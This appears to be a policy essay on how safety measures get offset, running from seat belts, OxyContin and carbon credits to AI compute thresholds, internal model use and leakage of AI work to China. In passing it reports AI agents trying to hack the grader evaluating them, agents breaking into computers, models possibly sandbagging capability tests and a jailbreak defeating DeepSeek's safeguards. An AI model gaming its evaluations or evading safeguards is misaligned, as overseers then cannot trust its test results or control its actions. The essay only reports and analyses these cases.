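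Other studies soon reached different results. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some careless driving, but the engineering gains were much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison can make seat belts seem to increase deaths. Cohen and Einav saw this in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), which used data on the American states from 1983 to 1997. Before they controlled for lasting differences between states, higher belt use went with more deaths, both inside and outside cars. New York's belt law, the first in the country, took effect in December 1984, and almost every other state followed at some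 point in the next eleven years. These different start dates let Cohen and Einav isolate the part of the rise in belt use that the laws had caused. That part clearly reduced deaths among people in cars.

Cohen and Einav tested for careless driving by looking at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a driver's belt can't protect. If belted drivers had become more reckless, more of these people should have died. The number of deaths didn't change significantly.

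Even so, belts saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal figure was 5,536. Deaths outside cars gave no sign of worse driving, so the gap may exist because the federal forecast was too high, not because people reacted to the policy by driving less carefully. Perhaps the laws mostly got cautious people to wear belts, since they are more likely to obey, and belts saved fewer of them because they crash less often.

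Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. They found that laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among car occupants by 5 to 9%. Most of their estimates for people outside cars were indistinguishable from zero, but a few, mainly ones that gave populous states more weight, showed an increase. So there may be some Peltzman effect, but it would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. In the period Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 people a year died inside vehicles and 5,000 outside them. A 5% cut in deaths inside vehicles would save 1,750 lives a year, and deaths outside would have to rise by 35% to offset that.

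Racing drivers seem to be different. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, safety changes between 1963 and 1973 did not change the number of driver casualties on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. A plausible reason is that racing drivers, unlike commuters, are paid to use added safety to go faster.

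### Efficient machines

Energy economists call the offset fraction the rebound effect. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, explain it with an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model would use 90 if the owner ran it the same amount. But cooling is now cheaper, so the owner runs it a little more and it uses 91. The extra use cancels one of the ten kilowatt-hours that would have been saved, so the rebound is 10%.

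Researchers mostly infer this from how people react to prices. If people drive 1% less when driving becomes 10% more expensive, they should drive about 1% more when a better engine makes it 10% cheaper, which undoes about a tenth of the fuel saving. In the studies that Gillingham and colleagues consider most reliable, this direct response mostly undoes 5 to 25% of the saving. People also spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make or use, such as flights. When this spending is included, the total undone is usually 20 to 40%.

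If Americans burn less oil, the world price falls and other people burn more. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that this undoes another 20 to 30% of the oil saved. This effect can't undo the whole saving, because the price stays lower only as long as total demand is lower.

The backfire claim goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who suggested in 1865 that more efficient use of energy could lead industry to use more of it. His argument depends on cheaper energy services making the whole economy grow. This growth effect is the part of the rebound with the least evidence. Energy use and efficiency have both risen for a century, but we can't observe how much energy the world would have used if efficiency had improved less. Some computer models of the economy produce massive backfire and others produce extra savings, depending on what their builders assume. Gillingham and colleagues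 found no convincing evidence of backfire. They guess that the total rebound is no more than 60% in most cases, though they accept that it could be larger.

A program in Mexico did partly backfire. It paid households to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Households that got a new refrigerator used only 7% less electricity than before, and those that got a new air conditioner used more. The new machines may have been bigger or quieter, which would have encouraged people to use them more.

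The air conditioners failed as a way to save electricity, but the households that chose to run them presumably ended up cooler. Gillingham and colleagues argue that a rebound is normally a benefit of an efficiency policy, unless the extra energy use severely harms others. The offset fraction measures only what a policy was meant to change, so it can make the policy look worse than it was for the people involved.

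### OxyContin and heroin

The offset was much larger when Purdue Pharma made its popular painkiller OxyContin harder to abuse. Each pill contains a large dose of the opioid oxycodone and releases it over twelve hours. People who wanted a high crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, Purdue replaced it with a version that turns gummy when crushed. In surveys, OxyContin misuse fell by about 40% over the next four years.

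Using monthly data, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) found in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to soar the next month. In the short run, they concluded, the new pill prevented some opioid deaths but caused an equal number of heroin deaths.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) reached a similar result in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* by comparing states. Before 2010, heroin death rates were almost the same in states with high and low OxyContin misuse. Afterward, they rose most where misuse had been highest. Each percentage-point drop in misuse due to the new pill was accompanied by 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues calculated that the reformulation could explain as much as 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013.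 They found no net effect on total overdose deaths, so *f* was again about 1.

Two of the three, Powell and Pacula, then studied a longer period in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (2021) and found that the offset kept growing. Once more people were buying illegal opioids, suppliers began to mix in fentanyl, which is cheap and much stronger than heroin, and it later got into cocaine as well. Powell and Pacula estimated that the reformulation added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017, when the death rate was more than twice what it would otherwise have been. If they are right, a measure that looked futile after three years had badly backfired after seven. The size of the 2017 figure is shaky, though, because it rests on a comparison with a hypothetical country with no exposure to the reformulation, which they warn means extrapolating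 well beyond their data.

Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, dispute the link between the reformulation and heroin deaths. Court-released records of every pain pill sold in the United States from 2006 to 2014 showed that OxyContin made up only 3% of oxycodone pills, or roughly 20% by strength. Most of the rest were generics that people could still crush. In cities with high OxyContin misuse, generic oxycodone replaced about 68% of the lost OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths later rose in places that had used a lot of generic oxycodone, but not particularly in places that had used a lot of OxyContin. When Zhang and Guth left out generics, they got the same results as the earlier studies.

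It's hard to say who is right. The sudden change in August and September 2010 would be quite a coincidence if the new pill had nothing to do with it. But Zhang and Guth could distinguish generic pills from OxyContin in national sales data, which the earlier studies couldn't do. Neither side finds that the reformulation reduced overdose deaths overall, so they disagree about whether it was futile or perverse.

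### Woodpeckers and waste gas

The US Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to kill an endangered animal or damage its habitat. The red-cockaded woodpecker, a protected bird, lives in old pine forest. If a landowner in North Carolina lets pines grow old, the birds may move in, and the owner may then be unable to sell the timber. The owner can avoid this by cutting the trees while they are young.

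*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) examined data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots there. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to log it, and the younger the trees were when cut. Daowei Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were especially likely to cut their timber, and to clear-cut it.

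This is good evidence that the Act gave some owners a reason to destroy habitat. We can't use it to work out what fraction of the Act's benefit was undone, because a count of logged plots doesn't measure how many birds the Act saved elsewhere. *Anti-Conservation Incentives*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of regulation, cites four studies as powerful evidence that the Act may be endangering species on private land. Even if it is, the Act could still have helped overall. In a follow-up, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early logging in North Carolina in the 1990s, and the Act reduced logging on national forests in the Pacific Northwest.

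Carbon credits could even make it profitable for some factories to produce waste gas just to destroy it. Under Joint Implementation, a scheme in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a plant could earn credits by destroying greenhouse gases and sell the credits to buyers who needed to meet emission targets. Some chemical plants produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne earned thousands of credits. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reported on prices in the Clean Development Mechanism, a sister scheme for developing countries. Factories there could destroy the gas for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008.

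Some Russian plants seem to have produced more waste gas to earn carbon credits for destroying it. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, found that waste gas generation at two plants rose dramatically between 2008, when they began earning credits, and 2013 (reported in Scientific American, *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*). In 2011, three large Russian projects dropped safeguards from their project documents and raised production to unprecedented levels (Carbon Pulse, *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*).

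Even a perfect credit scheme doesn't change total emissions, because each tonne a Russian plant cuts allows the buyer to emit a tonne. Its direct benefit is that countries meet their targets more cheaply. If a credit is false, the buyer still emits the tonne but nobody has cut one. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, judged that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits probably didn't represent real extra cuts. Global emissions may therefore have been about 600 million tonnes higher than if countries had met their targets at home. This estimate covers every kind of project, and most of the increase didn't come from the waste-gas plants.

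The sister scheme may have done better. According to Carbon Pulse, a study by the research institute Resources for the Future found that some factories had raised production during their baseline years, 2001 to 2004, and so received too many credits. Others received too few, and the two errors may have canceled out.

### What the large offsets have in common

| Measure | Offset fraction | How people adapted |
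|---|---|---|
| Seat belt laws | Close to 0 in most estimates | Possibly drove less carefully |
| Energy efficiency | 0.2 to 0.4 for households, probably below 0.6 in total | Used machines more and spent the savings |
| Crush-resistant OxyContin | About 1 by 2013, perhaps well above 1 by 2017 | Switched to generic pills or heroin |
| Woodpecker protection | Not measured | Logged before the birds arrived |
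| Credits for waste gas | Not measured | Made more gas to destroy |

After the OxyContin pill changed, people addicted to opioids switched to other drugs because they still wanted opioids and could easily find close substitutes. Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths rose fastest in states where use of both heroin and oxycodone had been high before 2010. A seat belt law doesn't take away anything that most drivers badly want, so they have little to replace.

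Governments wanted less gas in the atmosphere, but the scheme paid chemical plants for a proxy, the amount of gas they destroyed. A plant could therefore earn more by producing extra gas and destroying it, without reducing the amount in the atmosphere. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* finds that plants in the sister scheme produced significantly less waste gas in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it, which is fairly direct evidence that the payments affected production.

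The landowners had advance notice, because they could see woodpeckers on nearby land years before any arrived on theirs. Until then, they could legally cut their trees. The factories that raised their output in the baseline years may have been doing something similar. But a large offset doesn't require advance notice. Purdue stopped shipping the old pill on 5 August 2010 and began shipping the new one on 9 August, without any public announcement, and users still found substitutes.

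These conditions are a reasonable guide to where policies are likely to backfire, but not to how often they do. Researchers tend to study a policy for backfire when somebody already suspects it, and they rarely write about the many rules that people simply obey.

### Training just below a threshold

Several laws on frontier AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models is 10²⁶. Legislators use computation as a proxy for what a model can do because capability is hard to write into a statute and a company can calculate the computation before training begins.

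All three conditions above seem to apply. Training computation has close substitutes. A company can let a model think for longer when it answers, train a small model on the output of a larger one, or find better algorithms. The threshold is a proxy, and companies know in advance where it is set. A developer could stop at 95% of the threshold, avoid the duties, and have a model almost as capable as one just over it.

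This has happened with AI chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of powerful chips whose links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, slowed the link on its A100 chip to 400, left its computing power unchanged, and sold this close substitute in China as the A800. The slower link somewhat hampered large training runs, so the rule still had an effect. A year later officials fixed the problem by removing link speed from the test, so that the restrictions covered the A800 too.

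The argument that companies will keep training runs below a regulatory threshold rests mostly on incentives, and it is strongest for companies a little behind the frontier. A company that wants the best model in the world can't stay below 10²⁵ operations, which the leading models passed around 2023, and writing reports and running tests costs little compared with training. If companies are dodging the rule, a count of models by training compute should show a cluster just below the threshold and a gap just above it.

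Advance notice could also lead to a rush. The EU gave companies two extra years to comply for models already on the market by 2 August 2025, so they had a reason to release early, just as the landowners had a reason to log early. OpenAI released GPT-5, its flagship at the time, on 7 August. One release is weak evidence, but OpenAI apparently didn't think the extra two years were worth hurrying for.

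Whether training below a threshold counts as an offset depends on the threshold's purpose. It does if the threshold is meant to get powerful models tested, because a company that stays just under it avoids the tests. But if the threshold is meant to slow development, like the speed limits in Amodei's outline for a law, staying just under it is the intended result. The offset then comes from better algorithms, which let capabilities grow without more computation.

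Legislators can make a proxy harder to exploit. For example, the EU's law lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. OpenAI has proposed national requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. These would be closer to what legislators care about, but a capability test is also a proxy. A developer could train a model to do badly on the test, or the model might cheat on its own. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, the AI agents tried to hack the grader evaluating them.

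### Keeping the model inside the company

Many proposed safety rules take effect when a company releases a model to the public. But a company can also use an unreleased model internally, to write code or do research. If release becomes slower or more expensive, internal use is the obvious substitute.

How much this matters depends on where the danger is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that public use accounts for 60 of 100 units of risk and internal use for 40. A release rule halves the public risk, a direct benefit of 30 units. Companies respond by keeping models in-house for longer, which raises the internal risk by a quarter, or 10 units. Then *f* is about 0.33 and the rule is well worth having. If the split is instead 20 public and 80 internal, the same rule has a direct benefit of 10 units, but the same response adds 20 units of risk. Then *f* is 2 and the rule backfires.

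People who mainly fear that criminals will misuse chatbots would choose something like the first split. Amodei worries most that AI systems will build their successors faster than anyone can follow, which is a reason to prefer the second, because that work happens inside the companies. The EU's law covers little of that work, since it largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

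Companies use their models internally before releasing them, but it's much less clear that release rules make them do so for longer. The effect may well be small, because customers pay for released models and competitors are close behind. Measuring it would require the dates when companies first used each model internally, from before and after a rule took effect, and outsiders rarely get those dates. The evaluators whom Amodei has promised the same access as Anthropic's employees could in principle record them, at least for Anthropic. If rules applied from the start of internal use, companies couldn't avoid them by delaying release, although a company might then move the work abroad.

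### Safer models and bolder uses

The closest AI parallel to Peltzman's argument is the claim that safety research makes companies willing to take more risk. If safeguards make a model look safe enough, its developer may sell it to more people, connect it to more systems or let it act with less supervision.

The arithmetic depends on how much use grows. If a safeguard cuts the harm from each use by 90%, a company would have to deploy the model ten times as widely to bring total harm back to where it started. At five times the use, harm is half of what it was, and *f* is about 0.44. A weaker safeguard is much easier to undo. If it only halves the harm from each use, a mere doubling of use cancels it. (All of this assumes that the new uses are about as dangerous as the old ones. If the safeguard persuades a company to put a model in charge of a power grid, they won't be.)

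Evidence from seat belts suggests that the offset will be small, but evidence from Formula One suggests that it could be complete. AI companies look more like racing teams than like commuters, since they compete with each other and earn money from each new use. Both sides could cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kinds of answers those people rate highly. The method came partly out of safety research and made models better behaved, but it also helped turn them into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. We can't tell whether the world is safer or more dangerous as a result, because we can't see what the companies would have done without it.

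Wider use also has value in itself, as with the Mexican air conditioners. If people get medical advice or working software from a model that was previously too dangerous to sell, counting only the harms leaves out most of the effects.

Cohen and Einav tested whether seat belts make drivers careless by looking at deaths that belts can't prevent. A similar test for AI could look at harms that a safeguard doesn't affect. Suppose a company adds a filter that stops its model from helping with biological weapons, and then releases the model more widely because of the filter. The filter does nothing about fraud. If fraud involving that model rises after the release, and fraud involving similar models doesn't, the wider release has probably offset some of the filter's safety benefit.

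## Activity that moves to rivals and to places with weaker rules

A measure can lose its effect when the people it covers adapt, as car drivers and forest owners do, but also when people it doesn't cover do more of what it restricts. If one country limits the training of AI models, companies in another may train more of them. Many of the warnings about China come from this fear.

The full argument has four steps. First, a restriction applies to some developers but not others. Second, customers, investors or researchers move to the unrestricted developers. Third, those developers use the extra money and talent to advance faster than they otherwise would. Fourth, they are less careful, so what they build is more dangerous than what it replaces. Objectors usually offer evidence for the first step, which is rarely in doubt, and assume the other three. Someone who is 70% sure of each step, given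 the ones before it, should be only 24% sure of all four.

### When leakage becomes backfire

Leakage is the share of a restricted activity that moves to places or firms the restriction does not cover. If an American law stops 100 training runs and foreign companies carry out 25 more than they would have without the law, leakage is 25%.

The foreign runs may be more dangerous than the American ones they replace, or less. If *L* is leakage and *R* is the danger of a foreign run divided by the danger of an American one, the offset fraction is

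*f* = *L* × *R*

and the law backfires when *f* is above 1. At 25% leakage, foreign runs would have to be more than four times as dangerous for that to happen, and at 50% more than twice as dangerous. If foreign companies are exactly as careful as American ones, the law backfires only if leakage exceeds 100%, so that stopping 100 runs at home causes more than 100 abroad.

A country can also lose a lead without any leakage. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and stop completely, while Chinese companies carry on as before. No activity has moved, but the Chinese companies catch up after six months. If the Americans continue at half the Chinese speed, catching up takes a year, and at 90% it takes five years. In general, the lead lasts *g* ÷ (1 − *s*) months, where *g* is the lead in months and *s* is American speed as a fraction of Chinese speed. People who say that a slowdown will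 hand the lead to China are mostly making this argument about relative speed, which can hold even if no activity leaks.

### Factories and stem cells

Economists have studied leakage most closely in climate policy. A factory that has to pay for its carbon emissions may lose customers to a foreign factory that doesn't. Economists measure this leakage in tonnes of carbon dioxide, so their figures already account for foreign factories being dirtier. Carbon leakage is therefore itself an offset fraction.

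Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) pooled 25 studies in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* Most of the leakage estimates, nearly all from computer models, fell between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%. When the modelers added a charge on the carbon in imports, the average fell to 6%. Such models can also produce a backfire. In *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage*, Mustafa Babiker (2005) got leakage of up to 130% by assuming that foreign goods are perfect substitutes for domestic ones and that bigger producers have lower costs, so that whole industries move.

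*Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan, 2019) compared trade flows between 2004 and 2011 and found no evidence of leakage from the EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005. But carbon was cheap in those years and factories got most of their permits free, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of later prices, which rose above €80 a tonne. The Kyoto Protocol does seem to have caused leakage. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, 2015) estimated that countries with binding targets imported about 8% more carbon, embodied in goods, from countries without them.

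The 14% figure is a poor guide for AI. A software company can often switch from one model to another in an afternoon, and a developer with more customers can spread the cost of training over all of them. Both facts make AI look more like Babiker's model than like the cement trade. Whether the activity moves then depends on whether the rival has room to expand.

The other well-studied case is stem-cell research. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Private funding remained legal, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in state funding. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern tracked papers that built on the field's founding discoveries and compared them with papers on RNA interference, another young field, which the policy didn't affect.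 American stem-cell output fell 35 to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, after which output recovered thanks to elite universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners.

So some of the work moved to Americans with other funding, and some moved into international partnerships. Furman, Murray and Stern measured how far the United States fell behind, not how many extra experiments foreign laboratories did because of Bush's funding rules, so we can't calculate the leakage. To support the step about careless rivals, a critic of the policy could point to South Korea, where Hwang Woo-suk announced in 2004 that he had cloned a human embryo and taken stem cells from it. He had made up the results and used eggs from junior women in his laboratory. But this is one scandal, and there is no sign that American funding rules caused it.

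A limit on AI training would be more restrictive than Bush's policy was, because it would also apply to privately funded work. American researchers would have fewer ways around it at home, so they would have more reason to consider working abroad.

### Would customers and researchers go to China?

Customers would have little reason to leave at first, because under most pacing proposals companies keep selling the models they have. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an auditor check this, and then shift computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, a company reduces the share it uses for such research from 64% to 19% and increases the share it uses to serve customers from 19% to 51%. A company like that could cut its prices or offer more use for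 the same money.

Customers might start to switch to Chinese models once those models are about as good as American ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao 2026) reports that American developers were already building products on Chinese open models in the summer of 2026. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick 2026) points out that these models can spread through American chips and cloud services, so they don't need Chinese data centers.

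So far, researchers have moved mainly from China to the United States. Dan Wang, who writes about China's economy, says in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American companies attract many Chinese researchers with higher salaries, talented colleagues and much more computing power. A cap on research would make the computing power less of an attraction, but it would not give Chinese companies any more of it.

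Chinese AI companies are already short of chips, which is the main obstacle to the third step. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital hold Chinese laboratories back. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. New customers would bring a Chinese company revenue, but they would also use chips that its researchers want. If the company can't buy more chips, winning customers from an American rival could slow its research.

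Leakage from a modest slowdown is therefore probably low, at least while chips are scarce in China, though nobody has measured it. A long American halt could cause more leakage because it would give investors time to move their money and China time to build.

### A lead measured in months

Recent estimates of the American lead agree fairly well. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Wang puts it at six to nine months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) gave a possible lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A commenter in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, wrote that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, reached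 a benchmark score that an American model had first passed on 23 April.

These comparisons cover released models at today's speeds, but what matters for pacing is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. To work this out, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into two parts in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*. One part comes from China's own chips, talent and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, the use of American models in research, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

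If much of China's AI progress comes from American work, an American slowdown would slow China too, making leakage negative. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a benefit of pacing, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of Chinese progress is homegrown and 40% follows American progress. If American companies halve their speed, Chinese speed falls to 80% of what it was. A six-month American lead then lasts 20 months, instead of the 12 it would last if China kept its full speed. In practice, China's slowdown would be delayed, since Chinese companies could keep copying existing models until they had nearly caught up.

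In an essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The company wanted the time to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems, as Faisal (2026) reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. If every American company fell six weeks behind schedule and no Chinese company did, an American lead of 26 weeks would shrink to 20.

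### Forethought's case that America can afford to slow down

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) defends pacing in detail on national-security grounds. He uses "pacing" to mean measures such as a cap on the computing power that companies use for research while they go on deploying AI. He takes the safety case for granted and asks how far pacing would set the United States back in its competition with China.

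He first considers the possibility that a steadier pace would have no downside. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A steadier pace could plausibly prevent such setbacks, but nobody knows how many, and one company's problems over a summer are weak evidence about the whole industry.

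He also argues that a lead isn't real if China can steal it. The leading American companies are not on course to protect themselves from a foreign state, so time spent on security uses up some of the lead but also protects it.

His case rests mainly on computing power. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China, but leads by only a few months in research. The gap between individual companies is smaller, with a leading American company having about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so he estimates that the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI.

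Those two figures are consistent with research speed growing with the square root of computing power, since √3.5 is about 1.87. If that holds, an American company could match its Chinese rival's speed with 29% (1 ÷ 3.5) of its own computing power. If it used 57%, twice the rival's total, it would move about 1.4 times as fast and have 43% left for safety, security and customers.

Even if the two countries' models became equally good, Parrack adds, America could run nine times as many copies, as workers or as defenders against cyberattacks. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, America would have 8.5 units left for everything else and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. (If three American companies each matched the Chinese effort separately, it would be 15 to 1.)

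We can apply these figures to Larsen and Dean's proposal for a 15% cap starting in January 2027. They estimate that it would delay the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by about a year. Their example company would go from 64% to 15%, cutting its research computing by a factor of 4.3. A Chinese company that had 3.5 times less total computing power but still used 64% of it for research would then have slightly more research computing than the American one. By the square-root rule, the American company would move at about 90% of the Chinese company's speed, so a six-month American lead would last roughly five years.

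That is probably too optimistic. If American companies do research 1.9 times as fast, their lead should have grown, but it hasn't. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap is about the same now. Chinese companies must have made up the difference by copying, or because following is generally easier than leading. If they kept advancing at their recent pace, which has matched American progress, the same cap would slow American companies to about 48% of that pace, and their six-month lead would be gone in just under a year.

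Parrack could reply that computing power speeds up research more as AI systems do more of the work. And if China has stayed close by copying, pacing would slow China too. So the lead might last one year or five under the same cap, and the main thing to find out is how much of China's progress is copied.

His ninefold figure is on the high side. Wang says about seven, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of computing capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the more important objection that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one laboratory. It estimates that China had enough to match the leading American training runs when those used about 100,000 chips.

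Parrack says his argument could fail if China pools its computing power when America can't. But if America has nine times as much computing power as China, any American company with more than a ninth of America's total has more than all of China. Pooling would also leave China with little computing power for anything else, and CSIS expects a single frontier model to require millions of chips by 2030.

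Other critics think any risk to the lead is too much. Chris Brose, president of Anduril, a defense company that sells AI weapons, argues that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because better AI builds better AI. The columnist Thiessen (2026) quotes him in *The AI danger that matters most?* and contrasts the AI race with the Cold War, when America could answer Soviet missiles by building more of its own. If Brose is right about this feedback, the last months before it takes hold are the worst time to be overtaken. But the feedback requires chips as well as good models. By Parrack's figures, a Chinese company that pulled ahead would need AI that made its research 1.9 times as productive just to match the speed of an American rival working at full capacity.

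### What Chinese officials and advisers say

Beijing has rejected a slowdown since the idea became prominent in September. China's Foreign Ministry called the American proposals fearmongering meant to preserve American supremacy, according to Faisal. Experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate share the aim of containing China. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei's version of pacing includes keeping advanced chips from China.

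The most considered rejection came on 2 December at a forum in Hong Kong, which the South China Morning Post reported the next day. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold it back over one worry or another. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the discussion.

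This is the best evidence for the first step of the leakage argument. The speakers understood what Amodei and Altman were asking, agreed that the industry is already dealing with AI that helps build its successors, and still said no. Americans should not expect China to slow down out of courtesy. But Gao and Gong offered no evidence of leakage, because they described carrying on, not speeding up in response to an American slowdown.

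They also asked for more safety rules than the headlines implied. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is close to what Amodei wants speed limits for. Gong proposed mandatory incident reporting and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict rules and innovation coexist. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that companies may not know in advance which model will cross the limits set for it. That would be a problem for Gao's approach, because a regulator can't restrict only the dangerous systems without knowing which ones they are.

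Official Chinese warnings about AI have also grown stronger. In September the minister of state security published an essay naming six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

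The fourth step of the argument depends on Chinese companies being less careful in practice, which is harder to establish. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. That is a real difference in protection against misuse, though the result is now old. The test didn't measure which country's companies are more likely to lose control of an AI system, and the agents that broke into other people's computers in the summer of 2026 belonged to an American company, OpenAI.

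No one can calculate *R* from this. If the shortage of chips keeps leakage low, say at 20%, Chinese development would have to be more than five times as dangerous as the development it replaces for a slowdown to backfire by this route. *R* doesn't capture the separate worry that China will take the lead and use it for conquest or repression.

A joint slowdown would avoid both problems. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual agreement. For now the two governments have an AI risk dialogue and a system for notifying each other of incidents, both announced after Trump and Xi met in September. Kanchwala says their current status is unclear, and the officials responsible apparently held no follow-up meeting at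 the November Apec summit.

### Did chip controls slow China down?

American limits on chip sales to China, which began in October 2022, are a second test of the same mechanism. The restricted activity is supplying China with computing power for AI, and leakage is the share of the withheld computing power that China gets in other ways, by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centers or making more of its own.

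Chinese developers have said that the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the chip bans were his problem and money never had been. In its late 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training computation. Chan's 2026 testimony is consistent with this, but he also blamed a shortage of capital, which would have held Chinese companies back even without the controls.

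It is less clear that the controls widened the gap between the two countries' models. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, predicted in July that the gap would widen as the controls took effect. But a gap of six to nine months in late 2026 is no bigger than the average since 2023. The controls may still have helped, since the gap might have closed without them. Restrictions on chips also take perhaps two years to affect models, because companies keep using the chips they already have.

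The United States has made the test harder to interpret by changing its policy. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China on the condition that the US government receive a quarter of the revenue. Tang and Tran (2026) concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales help Chinese companies make up for their lack of computing power in the short term.

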